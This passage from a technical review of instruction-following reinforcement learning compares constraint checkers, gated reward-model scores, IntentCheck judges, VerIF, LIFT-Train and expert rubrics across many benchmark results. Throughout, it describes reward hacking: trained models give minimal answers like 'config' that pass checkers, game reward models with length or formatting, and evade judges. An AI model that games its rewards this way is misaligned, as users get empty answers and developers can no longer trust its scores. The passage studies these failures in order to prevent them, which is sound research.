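Qwen3-4B with reasoning is the clearest exception. Its AdvancedIF score rose by 3.48 points, about three times the standard deviation across repeated tests of the trained model. On FollowBench, the average fraction of constraints it satisfied rose from 76.30% to 80.05%. A model that had learned only to write bare tokens would not improve on AdvancedIF, so this one seems to have learned something useful about following instructions in general.

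The other wins are less impressive. Four of the 14 are on ComplexBench's format score, which covers output format and length and is the closest to what the models were trained on. In seven of the 14, the gain is no bigger than the standard deviation for one of the two models compared. The difference is that small in only seven of the 31 losses and ties. Excluding these small differences, constraint training helped in seven comparisons and hurt in 24.

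Reasoning seems to help at both sizes. On AdvancedIF, Qwen3-1.7B lost 5.64 points without reasoning and 0.25 with it, while Qwen3-4B lost 1.83 without it and gained 3.48 with it. A model that reasons first can draft an answer, count its words or check its format, and fix mistakes before submitting it. Its full answers may therefore pass more often, which would reduce the incentive to give thin ones. This explanation is plausible but untested. The reasoning runs also used a higher learning rate and a longer response limit, and the 4B reasoning run made one fewer pass through the data.

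Answer quality on IFBench fell in all five settings, including those with reasoning. Qwen3-4B with reasoning got better at meeting the expert-written criteria in AdvancedIF but worse at answering IFBench requests, which have constraints appended. It may have learned a real skill along with some shortcuts. The skill would explain most of the gain on AdvancedIF, because the criteria there often cover the content of the answer.

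The Olmo 3 Think models, 7B and 32B, both reason before answering, but only the 32B model lost chat quality. This makes it harder to conclude that reasoning prevents such a loss.

### Mathematics scores in Instella-MoE

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a larger constraint-only run with a different side effect, a lower mathematics score. Instella-MoE is an open model from the chip company AMD. It has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. After DPO, AMD trained it on constraints for 1,400 steps, with about 717,000 sampled responses and no KL penalty. Its IFEval score rose from 77.1 to 84.1, but its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 73.2 to 65.2, and its average over 11 tests fell by one point.

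None of those 11 tests uses a judge to rate open-ended answers, and the team gives no AlpacaEval score for this checkpoint. The team claims in its report that using deterministic checkers instead of a learned reward model "avoids reward hacking on long reasoning traces". The published scores can't support that claim for constraint prompts, because IFEval doesn't measure response quality.

The fall in mathematics shows that constraint training can weaken a skill unrelated to form. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so eight points is two or three problems. Still, scores also fell, by less, on the 2024 competition and on a test of graduate-level science questions. Some of the lower quality ratings in other constraint-only runs could have the same cause, because a model that reasons less well will also write worse explanations, even if it never takes a shortcut.

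AMD's team treated the constraint-trained model as a specialist and did not release it as the final Think model. They went back to the DPO checkpoint and trained it to match the specialist on constraint prompts and the DPO model on everything else. The resulting model scored 83.7 on IFEval and 73.4 on AIME 2025, so it kept most of the instruction-following gain and recovered the lost mathematics performance. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 45.8, one point below the DPO model's.

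This method protects other skills, but it would not remove shortcuts on constraint prompts, where the final model learns from the specialist. If the specialist answers with bare lists and single words, the final model will learn to do the same. AlpacaEval 2 would probably not detect this.

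## Adding a reward-model score to the constraint check

A full answer and a thin one get the same constraint reward if both pass the check. A reward model scores the whole response, so it might give them different scores. Pyatkin and colleagues tried combining the two signals on Tülu 3 8B, the model that had lost 36% of its AlpacaEval 2 score when they trained it on constraints alone.

### The rule and its cases

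Let V be a response's constraint reward and S its reward-model score. The final reward F is then:

```
if V > 0 and S > 7:    F = V + 1
if V > 0 and S <= 7:   F = V - 0.5
if V <= 0:             F = V
```

This is a gated reward, meaning that the reward model's score counts only if the response has already earned something from the checkers. Pyatkin and colleagues used Ai2's openly available 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its scores are not on a ten-point scale, and the team chose 7 because it was close to the model's mean score over a large set of responses.

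The table applies the rule to a prompt with five constraints, where V is the fraction met:

| Constraints met | S above 7 | S of 7 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The top and bottom rows also cover a prompt with a single constraint. A good answer that passes earns 2, and an empty one that passes earns 0.5. "Config" would therefore earn a quarter as much as the three-sentence explanation of the function. But it would still earn more than a good explanation that broke the constraint, which would earn 0.

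With partial credit, however, a thin response that meets two of five constraints earns −0.1, less than if it met none. It has to meet more than half to earn a positive reward. Quality also counts for more than the constraints, since a good answer that meets one of the five earns 1.2 and a thin answer that meets all five earns only 0.5.

That ranking depends on V being a fraction. For prompts with several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum, and with every weight set to 1, the same two answers would earn 2 and 4.5. The bonus and the penalty are 1.5 points apart, so a thin answer would score higher than a good one if it met at least two more constraints. No thin answer would get a negative reward either, because meeting any constraint makes V at least 1. Copying the constants 1 and 0.5 into a recipe with a different scale for V changes how much quality counts relative to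 meeting constraints.

### What the discount does inside a group

GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so the effect of a reward of 0.5 depends on what the other responses earned. Suppose that a prompt has one constraint and the model samples eight responses. One is an empty pass, and the others are good answers, most of which fail the check. The advantages are:

| Good answers that pass | Advantage of a good pass | Advantage of the empty pass | Advantage of a failure |
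|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +2.56 | +0.28 | −0.47 |
| 2 | +1.70 | −0.07 | −0.67 |

In the top row, the empty response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as without the reward model. The rewards in that group are one 0.5 and seven 0s, and after dividing by the standard deviation, a reward of 0.5 gives the same advantage as a reward of 1. The discount therefore disappears on the hardest constraints, where full answers rarely pass and the pressure toward thin answers is greatest. The empty response becomes less likely only once two good answers pass. Recipes that skip the division keep some of the discount, giving the empty response in the top row an advantage of +0.44 instead of +0.88.

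Suppose that full answers pass the constraint check 30% of the time and bare ones 95%, as in the earlier invented example, and that the reward model puts every full answer above the threshold and every bare one below it. Full answers then earn 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 on average, and bare ones earn 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. This improves on the constraint reward alone, under which bare answers earned about three times as much as full ones. But full answers stay ahead only if they pass at least 24% of the time, and the untrained Tülu model passed only 7% of the prompts in IFBench's "words" group.

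The reward model's scores will also sometimes be wrong, or at least differ from the developer's judgment. If only half of the full answers that pass the constraint check score above 7, the average reward for full answers drops to 0.375, and bare answers again earn more on average.

### How much constraint learning survived

After 1,100 steps with the gated reward, the model had kept most of its chat score:

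| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Gated reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gated run lost 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 12.2. It gained 5.0 points on IFEval and 4.5 on IFBench, compared with 11.1 and 19.1 for the constraint reward alone. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the gated model as "slightly lower on instruction following", which understates the loss of three quarters of the gain on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints. The remaining IFBench gain is also not very certain, because a score of 30 on 300 prompts has a sampling error of about 2.6 points.

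The gated run sampled 8 responses per prompt, while the main constraint-only runs sampled 16 and typically lasted about 2,000 steps. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from less training, which limits both shortcuts and learning. The constraint-only model must have passed through an IFBench score of about 30 on its way to 44.6. Measuring its AlpacaEval score at that point would be a simple way to check whether the gate did better than stopping training early.

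Scores also varied a lot between constraint-only runs. In the comparison with DPO, the same starting model reached only 30.6 on IFBench with GRPO and no reward model. The gated run scored lower than this run by 0.6 points on IFBench and about 3.6 on IFEval. It's therefore hard to give a single figure for how much the reward model reduced constraint learning.

The gated model was clearly better than Ai2's released Tülu 3 8B only on IFEval, whose constraint types it had been trained on. It scored about one point higher on IFBench and about three points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

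AlpacaEval also tests requests without appended constraints, so the recovery to 31.6 doesn't show that the model stopped taking shortcuts on constrained prompts. Its judge and the reward model may also both score certain traits higher, such as length, in which case training on the reward model would raise the judge's score. Rating the gated model's IFBench responses against the request, as Pyatkin and colleagues did for the constraint-only model, would directly test whether it still takes shortcuts. The experiment is encouraging, but it covers only one model, one threshold and one bonus size.

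### A threshold for each prompt

A single threshold assumes that a score of 7 means the same thing for a poem as for a tax question. The usual way of training a reward model gives little reason to expect this. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, a paper on choosing reward functions automatically, give the standard loss for a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ to the same prompt x:

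loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt does not change the loss. Training therefore does not set a common level for scores across prompts.

Suppose responses to the poem prompt score between 2 and 6, and responses to the tax question between 8 and 12. With a threshold of 7, every poem that passes its one constraint earns 0.5 and every tax answer that passes earns 2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both groups get the same advantages as under the constraint reward alone, even if the reward model ranked all the responses correctly.

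*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that avoids this problem. The team, at the Russian company T-Tech, was adapting Qwen3-32B to serve more than 200 internal applications. Instruction-following and formatting errors made up 37.9% of the failures they found in production. They started with 54 handwritten constraints, expanded them automatically to 43,000, and built 26,000 training examples.

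When trained on checkers alone, the model soon learned to write minimal, "semantically empty" responses that passed. This usefully adds to the evidence from open recipes, because the five constraint-only reruns used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

To fix this, they score a teacher model's answers to each prompt with a reward model and take the mean. They penalize any response that passes the checkers but scores below that mean. Because each prompt has its own mean, an empty answer to the poem prompt is compared with the teacher's poems rather than with tax advice.

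This also accounts for some of the quality loss that the constraint itself causes. If the teacher has to write a recipe without repeating a word, its answers will be terse too, and the threshold will be lower. But the developer needs a teacher that can meet the constraint. If the teacher breaks the rule and writes ordinary recipes, the threshold will be too high for any answer that follows the rule.

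The resulting model's score on a Russian version of IFEval rose from 0.787 to 0.827. Its chat scores rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on Arena Hard Ru, a public test that compares answers to difficult requests, but fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on the company's own benchmark. About 63% of the company's traffic is classification and information extraction, so the fall may have little to do with thin prose. The model gained less on IFEval than Pyatkin and colleagues' gated model (4.0 points against 5.0), but the languages, models and amounts of training all differ.

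### Gate or weighted sum

The simplest alternative to a gate is to add the two signals:

reward = (1 − w) × V + w × S

where w is the weight on quality and S is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that fails the check can now earn something for being good. The table returns to the tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, with invented scores and w set to 0.6:

| Response | V | S | Gate at 0.7 | Gate at 0.5 | Sum |
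|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31-word recipe, no repeated word | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary recipe | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| "Tiramisu" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

The sum produces the ranking most users would probably want. At a threshold of 0.7, the gate can't distinguish the short recipe from the single word. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 fixes that, but the single word still scores higher than the ordinary recipe.

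The sum lets the model trade constraint satisfaction for quality. With a weight of 0.6 on S, the model earns a higher reward by breaking a constraint whenever obeying it would lower S by more than 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. At a weight of 0.8, that limit falls to 0.25, and the ordinary recipe scores higher than the short one (0.72 against 0.68). A developer who needs valid JSON every time would not want to allow this trade at all.

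With a gate, a high reward-model score S can't make up for meeting no constraints, and a response just above the threshold gets the same reward as an excellent one. An advantage of this flat reward is that the model gains nothing by pushing S further above the threshold. Under a sum, every increase in S raises the reward, whether it comes from a better answer or from a quirk of the reward model.

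Yoon and colleagues used a judge instead of a reward model, adding 0.1 for a good passing response and subtracting nothing for a poor one. Without a penalty, a shortcut that passes earns 1 and a good passing response earns 1.1, so a slightly higher pass rate is enough to favour the shortcut.

Few published papers compare the two designs. *VerIF* (2025) uses a sum, in the form of a plain average of code checks and a reasoning model's yes-or-no verdicts, but those verdicts cover the softer constraints in the prompt rather than overall quality. *VeriGate* (2026) compares a gate with an always-on sum and finds the gate more effective. That experiment added a verifier's reward to a score for each step of a solution, so it is only weak evidence about requests with appended constraints.

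Averaging can cause problems even when only constraint scores are combined. *ScopeIF* (2026) gives graded credit for near misses and warns that several partial scores might outweigh fully satisfying a constraint. Its reward therefore rises by a guaranteed amount with each newly satisfied constraint. A developer could limit the quality score in the same way, so that it never outweighs a constraint, but then "Tiramisu" would always score higher than the ordinary recipe.

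Tsymboi and colleagues also tried combining the signals in a single training run, mixing prompts from three domains (constraints, tool use and general requests), each with its own reward. In an 8-billion-parameter model, training on constraints and tool use raised the Russian IFEval score from 0.731 to 0.801. Adding the general requests, which a reward model scored, lowered it to 0.687, below the original score.

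The company settled on training a separate model for each reward and merging their weights. At 32 billion parameters, the merged model scored 0.799 on Russian IFEval, compared with 0.770 for joint training from the same starting point. It kept only 0.012 of the 0.040 gain made by the model trained on the constraint reward. Like the gate, merging recovered general quality but lost most of the constraint learning.

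### Whether a general score measures the right thing

Like a judge's single rating, a reward model's score can mix how well a response answers the request with how well it obeys the constraint. If the reward model is given the whole prompt, it may reward a response for meeting the constraint when the checker has already done so. If it is given only the request, without the constraint, it may lower a good answer's score for odd wording that the constraint requires.

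Reward models also judge exact constraints poorly. Feng and colleagues examined the 50 best classification models on RewardBench 2, a test in which a reward model has to prefer one good response over three worse ones. On a sample of 400 prompts, the leading model was right 87.19% of the time overall but only 57.14% on precise instruction following. Similarly, none of the dedicated reward models that Wen and colleagues tested ranked responses well by the constraints those responses met.

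That weakness matters less here because the checker already covers the exact constraints. The reward model only has to detect that "config" doesn't explain a function. The same leading model scored 99.13% on the benchmark's "focus" category, which tests whether a response stays on the subject, so it should easily detect crude shortcuts. A reward model that ignored constraints entirely would even separate its role from the checker's more cleanly.

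The objection is stronger for answers in the middle. The 31-word recipe and a low-effort 15-word one might both fall below the threshold, and the model would then get no reward for the extra ingredients. Goldstein and colleagues reward separate requirements on form and content instead of using an overall score. With this method, no sampled response was both highly rewarded and shorter than 30 words, but the share of such responses reached 38% when they trained on IFTrain's checkers alone.

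### Gaming the reward model

A model can also learn to raise its reward-model score without improving its answers. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat, with different sources of reward. With each of three reward models, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 31.99 to 0.00. The GSM8K instructions required a row of hash signs before the final answer, but the trained models put every answer in the boxed format that a different mathematics dataset called for.

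Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, but the box may have had no effect on the reward models' scores rather than raising them. In either case, the trained models broke an explicit formatting rule and the reward models did not penalize it. A one-line checker would have caught the mistake, so this case supports using both signals more than it supports dropping the reward model.

Length is the more familiar problem. Feng and colleagues report that training with GPT-5 as the judge made responses about 30% longer than training that relied partly on fixed rules. With their three reward models, average length increased in only two of the six runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, all three lowered the quality of chat answers as rated by GPT-5, from 68.97 to between 58.73 and 65.13.

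Tsymboi and colleagues saw a reward model encourage longer responses. When they added the company's preference data to the reward model's training data, the average response on the in-house benchmark grew from 286 to 362 tokens, while the score fell from 70.73 to 68.58. Their general recipe already included a higher KL coefficient and a penalty for responses that exceeded a typical length for the prompt.

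A reward model's preference for long answers might help in constraint training by counteracting the constraint reward, which often favours short ones. But the two biases may not be equal in size, and on prompts with a minimum word count both favour padding. The gate limits the damage because extra length adds no reward once the score is above the threshold. Below the threshold, a trick that raises the score just enough to cross it adds 1.5 points.

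A score computed by a program can also protect against a gamed reward model. For translation, Feng and colleagues added a reward-model score, with equal weight, to BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On one translation test, Llama-3.1-8B's BLEU score rose from 21.04 to 26.61 when trained with the sum, but fell to 0.00 with the reward model alone. The two runs also used different rewards for the other tasks. With Qwen3-8B, the sum and the reward model alone gave almost the same result, so the protection may matter only when the reward model fails badly.

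### The argument for checkers alone

Some developers would leave the reward model out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable by code wherever possible. Code checks take little compute and are consistent, and developers can work out what behavior they encourage, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. AMD's team gave a similar reason in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* for relying on deterministic checkers.

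The practical points are sound. The gated Tülu run needed an 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a model of the same size, although the gating rule lets a developer skip scoring any response that meets no constraints. Checkers are also much easier to inspect than reward models. Anyone who reads the code for "no word more than five times" can predict that a one-word response will pass, but nobody can list a reward model's weaknesses that way.

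But predicting a shortcut doesn't remove it. The argument works well for a mathematics problem, where the program checks the task itself. A constraint checker doesn't check whether the response answers the request, so it leaves much more room for shortcuts than any reward model is likely to. *What Broke & Why* concedes that code mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness and that learned rewards have a place there. By that standard, a prompt such as "explain why bread rises, using exactly five numbers" needs both a code check and a learned reward.

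AMD's recipe sets a condition for receiving the constraint reward, but code checks that condition too. A response earns credit only if it contains a properly formed reasoning block, so a model could meet the condition by reasoning at length and then answering with just the word "config".

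## Intent checks, judges and content requirements inside the reward

A general quality score can be low for "config" without showing what is missing from it. Some developers instead ask a language-model judge a more specific question, such as whether the response does what the user wanted, or whether one section of a document covers a particular topic. They then include the judge's answers in the reward.

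### IntentCheck

Guo and colleagues add a single yes-or-no verdict, which they call IntentCheck. By default the judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It reads the response next to the instruction, presumably with the code-checked constraints removed, and works through four checks:

1. Does the response meet the main objective and include everything the instruction requires?
2. Is it logically coherent?
3. Does it suit the type of instruction? A question needs a complete answer, a task needs steps that someone could carry out, and a creative prompt needs original work that serves its purpose.
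4. Is it safe?

The judge must answer NO if any check fails, even if the response partly completes the task. The reward is 1 if IntentCheck, the code checks and the judged criteria (such as style) all return 1, and 0 otherwise.

In a run without IntentCheck, one prompt asked the model to say whether a restaurant review was positive or negative and briefly explain why. It also required all capitals, at least two italic passages and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The model wrote "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY". This meets all three constraints on form but doesn't classify the review, so a correct IntentCheck verdict would reduce its reward to 0.

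This rule fixes a weakness of the reward-model gate. Under that gate, GRPO could still reinforce an empty response that passed the constraint check if every full answer in its group failed it. With IntentCheck, all the responses in such a group earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

The protection depends on how often the judge accepts a bare answer by mistake. Suppose the judge accepts every full answer, and use the earlier invented pass rates of 30% for full answers and 95% for bare ones. Bare answers then earn less reward on average than full ones if the judge accepts fewer than about 32% of them (0.30 / 0.95). If full answers pass only 7% of the time, the limit drops to about 7%. If the judge rejects half of the full answers, both limits are halved.

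Strictness can therefore backfire. A judge that isn't told about the ban on repeated words might reject the 31-word tiramisu recipe for lacking quantities, which would earn it 0, the same as the single word "Tiramisu".

### Trip wires

Guo and colleagues measure whether IntentCheck works by using a separate set of instructions, called trip wires, designed to tempt a model into a shortcut. Each trip wire has a list of patterns that indicate a shortcut. For example, one pattern for the instruction to write a blog title "like <<title>>" is the placeholder itself. The hack rate is the share of trip wires where the model's response matches at least one pattern.

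The hack rate isn't part of the reward. If the reward penalized "<<title>>", the model could learn to write "<<heading>>" instead, which would lower the hack rate without giving the user a title. Because training doesn't directly penalize the patterns the hack rate counts, a falling rate is better evidence that the model is taking fewer shortcuts.

Even if a developer keeps the listed patterns out of the reward, training 20 models and releasing the one with the lowest hack rate still selects for a model that avoids those patterns, whether or not it answers the requests.

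### Hack rates and benchmark scores

Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run with code checks alone, the rate peaked at 65.74%. This peak is hard to reconcile with the 14.53%, because removing the judged criteria reportedly raised the rate only slightly, and they don't identify which run or checkpoint produced the 14.53%. IntentCheck clearly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

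The highest IFEval score with IntentCheck was 87.43%, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 90.0% for the model trained without it, so the check seems to have lowered the score by at least 2.6 points. Some of those points probably came from shortcuts, which IFEval counts as passes.

The full recipe still improved constraint following a lot. This table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an average over 12 tests of general ability:

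| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.64 | 66.95 |
| Trained with a 32B judge | 83.73 | 67.18 |
| Trained with a 7B judge | 81.89 | 64.70 |

Training with the 7B judge reduced shortcuts nearly as much as training with the 32B judge, but the model trained with the 7B judge lost 2.25 points of general ability. A small judge may be able to detect a copied placeholder but still assess ordinary answers poorly.

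For soft criteria such as style, the judge normally works through a checklist of specific questions. Replacing each checklist with a single question lowered the IFEval score by 4.25 points and the general average by 3.15.

The evidence on response quality is weaker. On WildBench, a test of open-ended requests from real users, the 7B model's score rose from 18.32 to 30.72. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged both the training responses and this test, so the model may have learned what that judge prefers. On FollowBench, where GPT-4o judged the open-ended questions, the score rose less, from 52.01% to 56.09%, and the 7B model's score on content constraints fell from 57.60% to 48.80%. If there were 25 prompts at each of the five levels, as the round percentages suggest, that is a loss of 11 prompts out of 125. The loss could be noise, since the 32B model gained 1.6 points on the same prompts, but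 an intent check ought to help with content constraints in particular.

### Code for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones

*VerIF* gives the judge a larger share of the reward. It divides constraints into hard ones, which code can check, and soft ones, such as tone, which need judgement. The code returns 1 if the response meets every hard constraint, and the judge, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B, returns 1 if the response meets every soft one. The reward is the average of the two, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

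The VerIF team built their prompts from existing pairs of instructions and responses. They had a language model write constraints that each response already satisfied, and they set length limits from the response's actual length. If the extracted constraints are accurate, every prompt has at least one answer that meets both the request and the constraints, which largely avoids the conflicts that come from appending constraints at random. The 22,000 prompts have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints are soft.

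The team trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with different parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code and judge combined | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

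Multi-IF tests constraints over several turns of conversation in several languages. CFBench is a Chinese-language test with ten categories of constraint. Training with code checks alone lowered the CFBench score by four points, while each version with a judge raised it by at least seven. This fits the idea that a model trained on a code-only reward learns to neglect everything the code doesn't check. But removing the judge also removes more than three quarters of the constraints from the reward, so the comparison isn't a clean test of that idea.

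The combined reward didn't damage chat scores the way training on code checks alone did in other experiments. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The Tülu gain is less impressive than it looks because the model had not been through preference tuning, and its very low starting score left plenty of room to improve. The model that lost 36% of its AlpacaEval score in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment had already been through DPO. The VerIF team also stopped training when IFEval scores stopped improving, and usually found the best checkpoint within 200 steps, compared with about 2,000 steps in the Pyatkin experiment.

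An AlpacaEval score for the code-only run would show whether the judge protected chat quality, but the paper gives none.

### Whether soft constraints cover the request

A soft constraint can be about content without requiring an answer. Suppose the prompt is "Explain why bread rises, in a cheerful tone, using exactly five numbers". The table shows the reward each response would earn if both judges made no mistakes:

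| Response | IntentCheck rule | VerIF average |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful explanation with five numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Cheerful explanation with six numbers | 0 | 0.5 |
| "0 1 2 3 4" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Hooray! 0 1 2 3 4!" | 0 | 1 |

The last response gets full marks under the average because it is cheerful and has five numbers. This reward does not depend on whether the response explains bread. If the soft constraint were "emphasise the role of yeast", the model would have to write something about bread, although a sentence praising yeast might still be enough.

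VerIF's training data contains both kinds of soft constraint. The prompt for generating them asks for constraints on tone, languages and layout, and on the "core meaning, focus, or conceptual emphasis" of the response. The language model writes these from a real answer, so they often describe something a good answer should contain. Many training prompts therefore have at least an indirect check that the response fulfils the request.

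By contrast, the instructions for building a second dataset, used to train a smaller judge, explicitly rule out generating checkers for the task itself or its quality. This makes sense for a tool that should measure only constraints, but a judge trained this way gets no practice deciding whether a response answers the request.

Averaging also leaves some pressure towards thin answers. Suppose bare answers pass the hard constraints 95% of the time and always fail the soft ones, so they earn 0.48 on average. Full answers pass the hard constraints 30% of the time. If a prompt has five soft constraints and a full answer has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it meets all five 59% of the time and earns 0.45 on average. The judge helps a great deal, since bare answers earned more than three times as much as full ones under the constraint reward alone, but bare answers still earn slightly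 more.

Multiplying the two verdicts would reverse it, because a bare answer that failed the soft constraints would earn 0. VerIF mentions multiplication as an option but uses the average, which still gives a training signal when no response meets every constraint.

### LIFT-Train: requirements for each section

Goldstein and colleagues include content requirements in the reward. The tasks in LIFT-Bench and its accompanying training set, LIFT-Train, usually involve writing a document with a given outline and separate requirements for each section. A judge checks the content requirements, and code checks others, such as the language or how often a word appears.

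The reward is the benchmark's own score, which gives 10% of the weight to the share of outline requirements met and 90% to the share of all other requirements met. Those other requirements include the code-checked ones within each section, so a well-formatted document with no meaningful content can earn far more than zero. Suppose each section has two judged requirements and two code-checked ones. A response that follows the outline and meets every code-checked requirement but fails every judged one earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

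The reward still strongly favours a real document. A document that follows the outline and meets all six judged requirements earns 0.625 even if it breaks five of the six code-checked ones. A model therefore has little to gain from leaving out content to meet the code-checked requirements.

This is nearly the reverse of the original problem, in which the reward depended entirely on form. A developer who needs every code check to pass might find this approach too lenient toward responses that fail some.

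### What the scoped judge gets wrong

A scoped judge, as Goldstein and colleagues call it, receives the text that a requirement applies to instead of the whole document, along with a short made-up request for that section and a single criterion. It scores the text from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

They compared the judge, Gemma-4-31B, with human annotators on 305 pairs of a requirement and a response. The humans found that 227 responses met the requirement and 78 did not:

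| Gemma-4-31B | Reads only the relevant text | Reads the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a valid response | 221 of 227 | 224 of 227 |
| Accepts an invalid response | 45 of 78 | 68 of 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.730 | 0.541 |

Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms separately for valid and invalid responses, then averages the two results, so the larger group doesn't dominate. A judge that accepted everything would score 0.43. Reading only the relevant text clearly helps, probably because the judge doesn't have to find the right passage in a long document.

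But the scoped judge still accepted 58% of the invalid responses. In a rule like IntentCheck's, that error rate would let bare answers win in the earlier example. The comparison is a little unfair, because the invalid responses in this test came from attempts to write the document. Many were probably near misses, and an empty section should be much easier to reject.

The reward can also tolerate a lenient judge because it averages many verdicts. On this sample, a valid passage has a 97% chance of passing and an invalid one a 58% chance. Meeting a requirement therefore still raises the expected credit for it, by 0.40 compared with 1 for a perfect judge. A larger risk is that the model learns to produce a type of invalid text that the judge accepts nearly every time.

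### Training without the length collapse

When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train, its median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. Training the same model on IFTrain reduced the median to 18 words.

The outlines could explain much of this difference on their own. Even the shorter outlines have about four lowest-level sections on average, and the code checks that each section has at least one paragraph. A response of only a few words would fail that check regardless of the judge.

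Goldstein and colleagues therefore ran a control with "flat" prompts, which have no outline. Each prompt lists its requirements in ordinary prose, as in IFEval, and they apply to the whole response. The reward still includes judged content. They report that this run was also healthy, with no collapse in length. This result is more convincing because no outline forces the model to write several paragraphs. It also suggests that the judge can reject the crudest shortcuts even when it checks a whole response instead of a short passage.

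The control still differs from IFTrain in two important ways. As the team acknowledge, its requests are all for documents on encyclopedic topics, while IFTrain uses a wide range of requests from real conversations. Asking for a document encourages a long answer. The control's constraints are also easier to satisfy in a long answer. The released LIFT-Train data has rules on language, capital letters, emoji and keywords, but leaves out the kinds of constraint found in IFTrain, such as using no word twice. If few of its constraints are more likely to be broken as an answer gets longer, there is less pressure to shorten answers.

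The paper doesn't report a cleaner control, which would keep the flat prompts and remove only the judged requirements from the reward. If responses collapsed in that run, the content requirements would probably be what had prevented collapse before.

### The small gain on IFBench

Avoiding shortcuts did not teach the model to follow unfamiliar constraints. The table adds LIFT-Train to the earlier IFTrain results, both after 180 steps:

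| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

On IFBench's 300 prompts, the gain from 0.270 to 0.278 is only two or three more passes, so it could easily be chance. The gains on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are tiny too. LIFT-Train did no visible harm on these outside tests, but its large improvement is on its own benchmark, which uses the same generator, scoring rule and judge model as the training data.

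Some of IFTrain's 16-point gain on IFBench comes from shortcuts, so the gap between the two training sets overstates the difference in useful skill. But a model that had learned to follow difficult constraints in full answers should still gain much more than 0.8 points. LIFT-Train gives little practice with such constraints, so this result can't show whether content requirements themselves make them harder to learn.

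Goldstein and colleagues also tried adding a subset of IFTrain's constraints to their data. This mixture is the most relevant to shortcuts because it combines hard code checks with content requirements. They compared the mixtures using Qwen3-32B's scores on LIFT-Bench and found little difference overall. An IFBench pass rate and response quality ratings for the run with the added constraints would show whether a model can learn the hard constraints without giving worse answers.

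### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. It can cover content, style and exact form, and the reward can depend on how many criteria the response meets. LIFT-Train generates its criteria automatically, while other work starts from criteria written by people.

He et al., who created the AdvancedIF benchmark, use expert-written examples to train a model that generates rubrics for many more prompts. They also fine-tune a judge on human verdicts, because an off-the-shelf model gave worse results. Training Llama 4 Maverick with this system raised its AdvancedIF score by 6.7 percentage points.

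In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) go further and have experts write all the criteria. Their training set has 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. The main part of the reward is the share of required criteria that the response meets, so meeting 28 out of 30 earns much more than meeting 15. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 15.5 percentage points on held-out prompts of the same kind, 8.4 on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations.

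These gains are far larger than LIFT-Train's 0.9 points on AdvancedIF, but the models and starting scores differ. Mehta and colleagues also work at Surge AI, which supplied the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF. They describe the benchmark as independently developed, but its rubrics may resemble their training rubrics in wording and emphasis. The MultiChallenge result is therefore better evidence that the training transfers.

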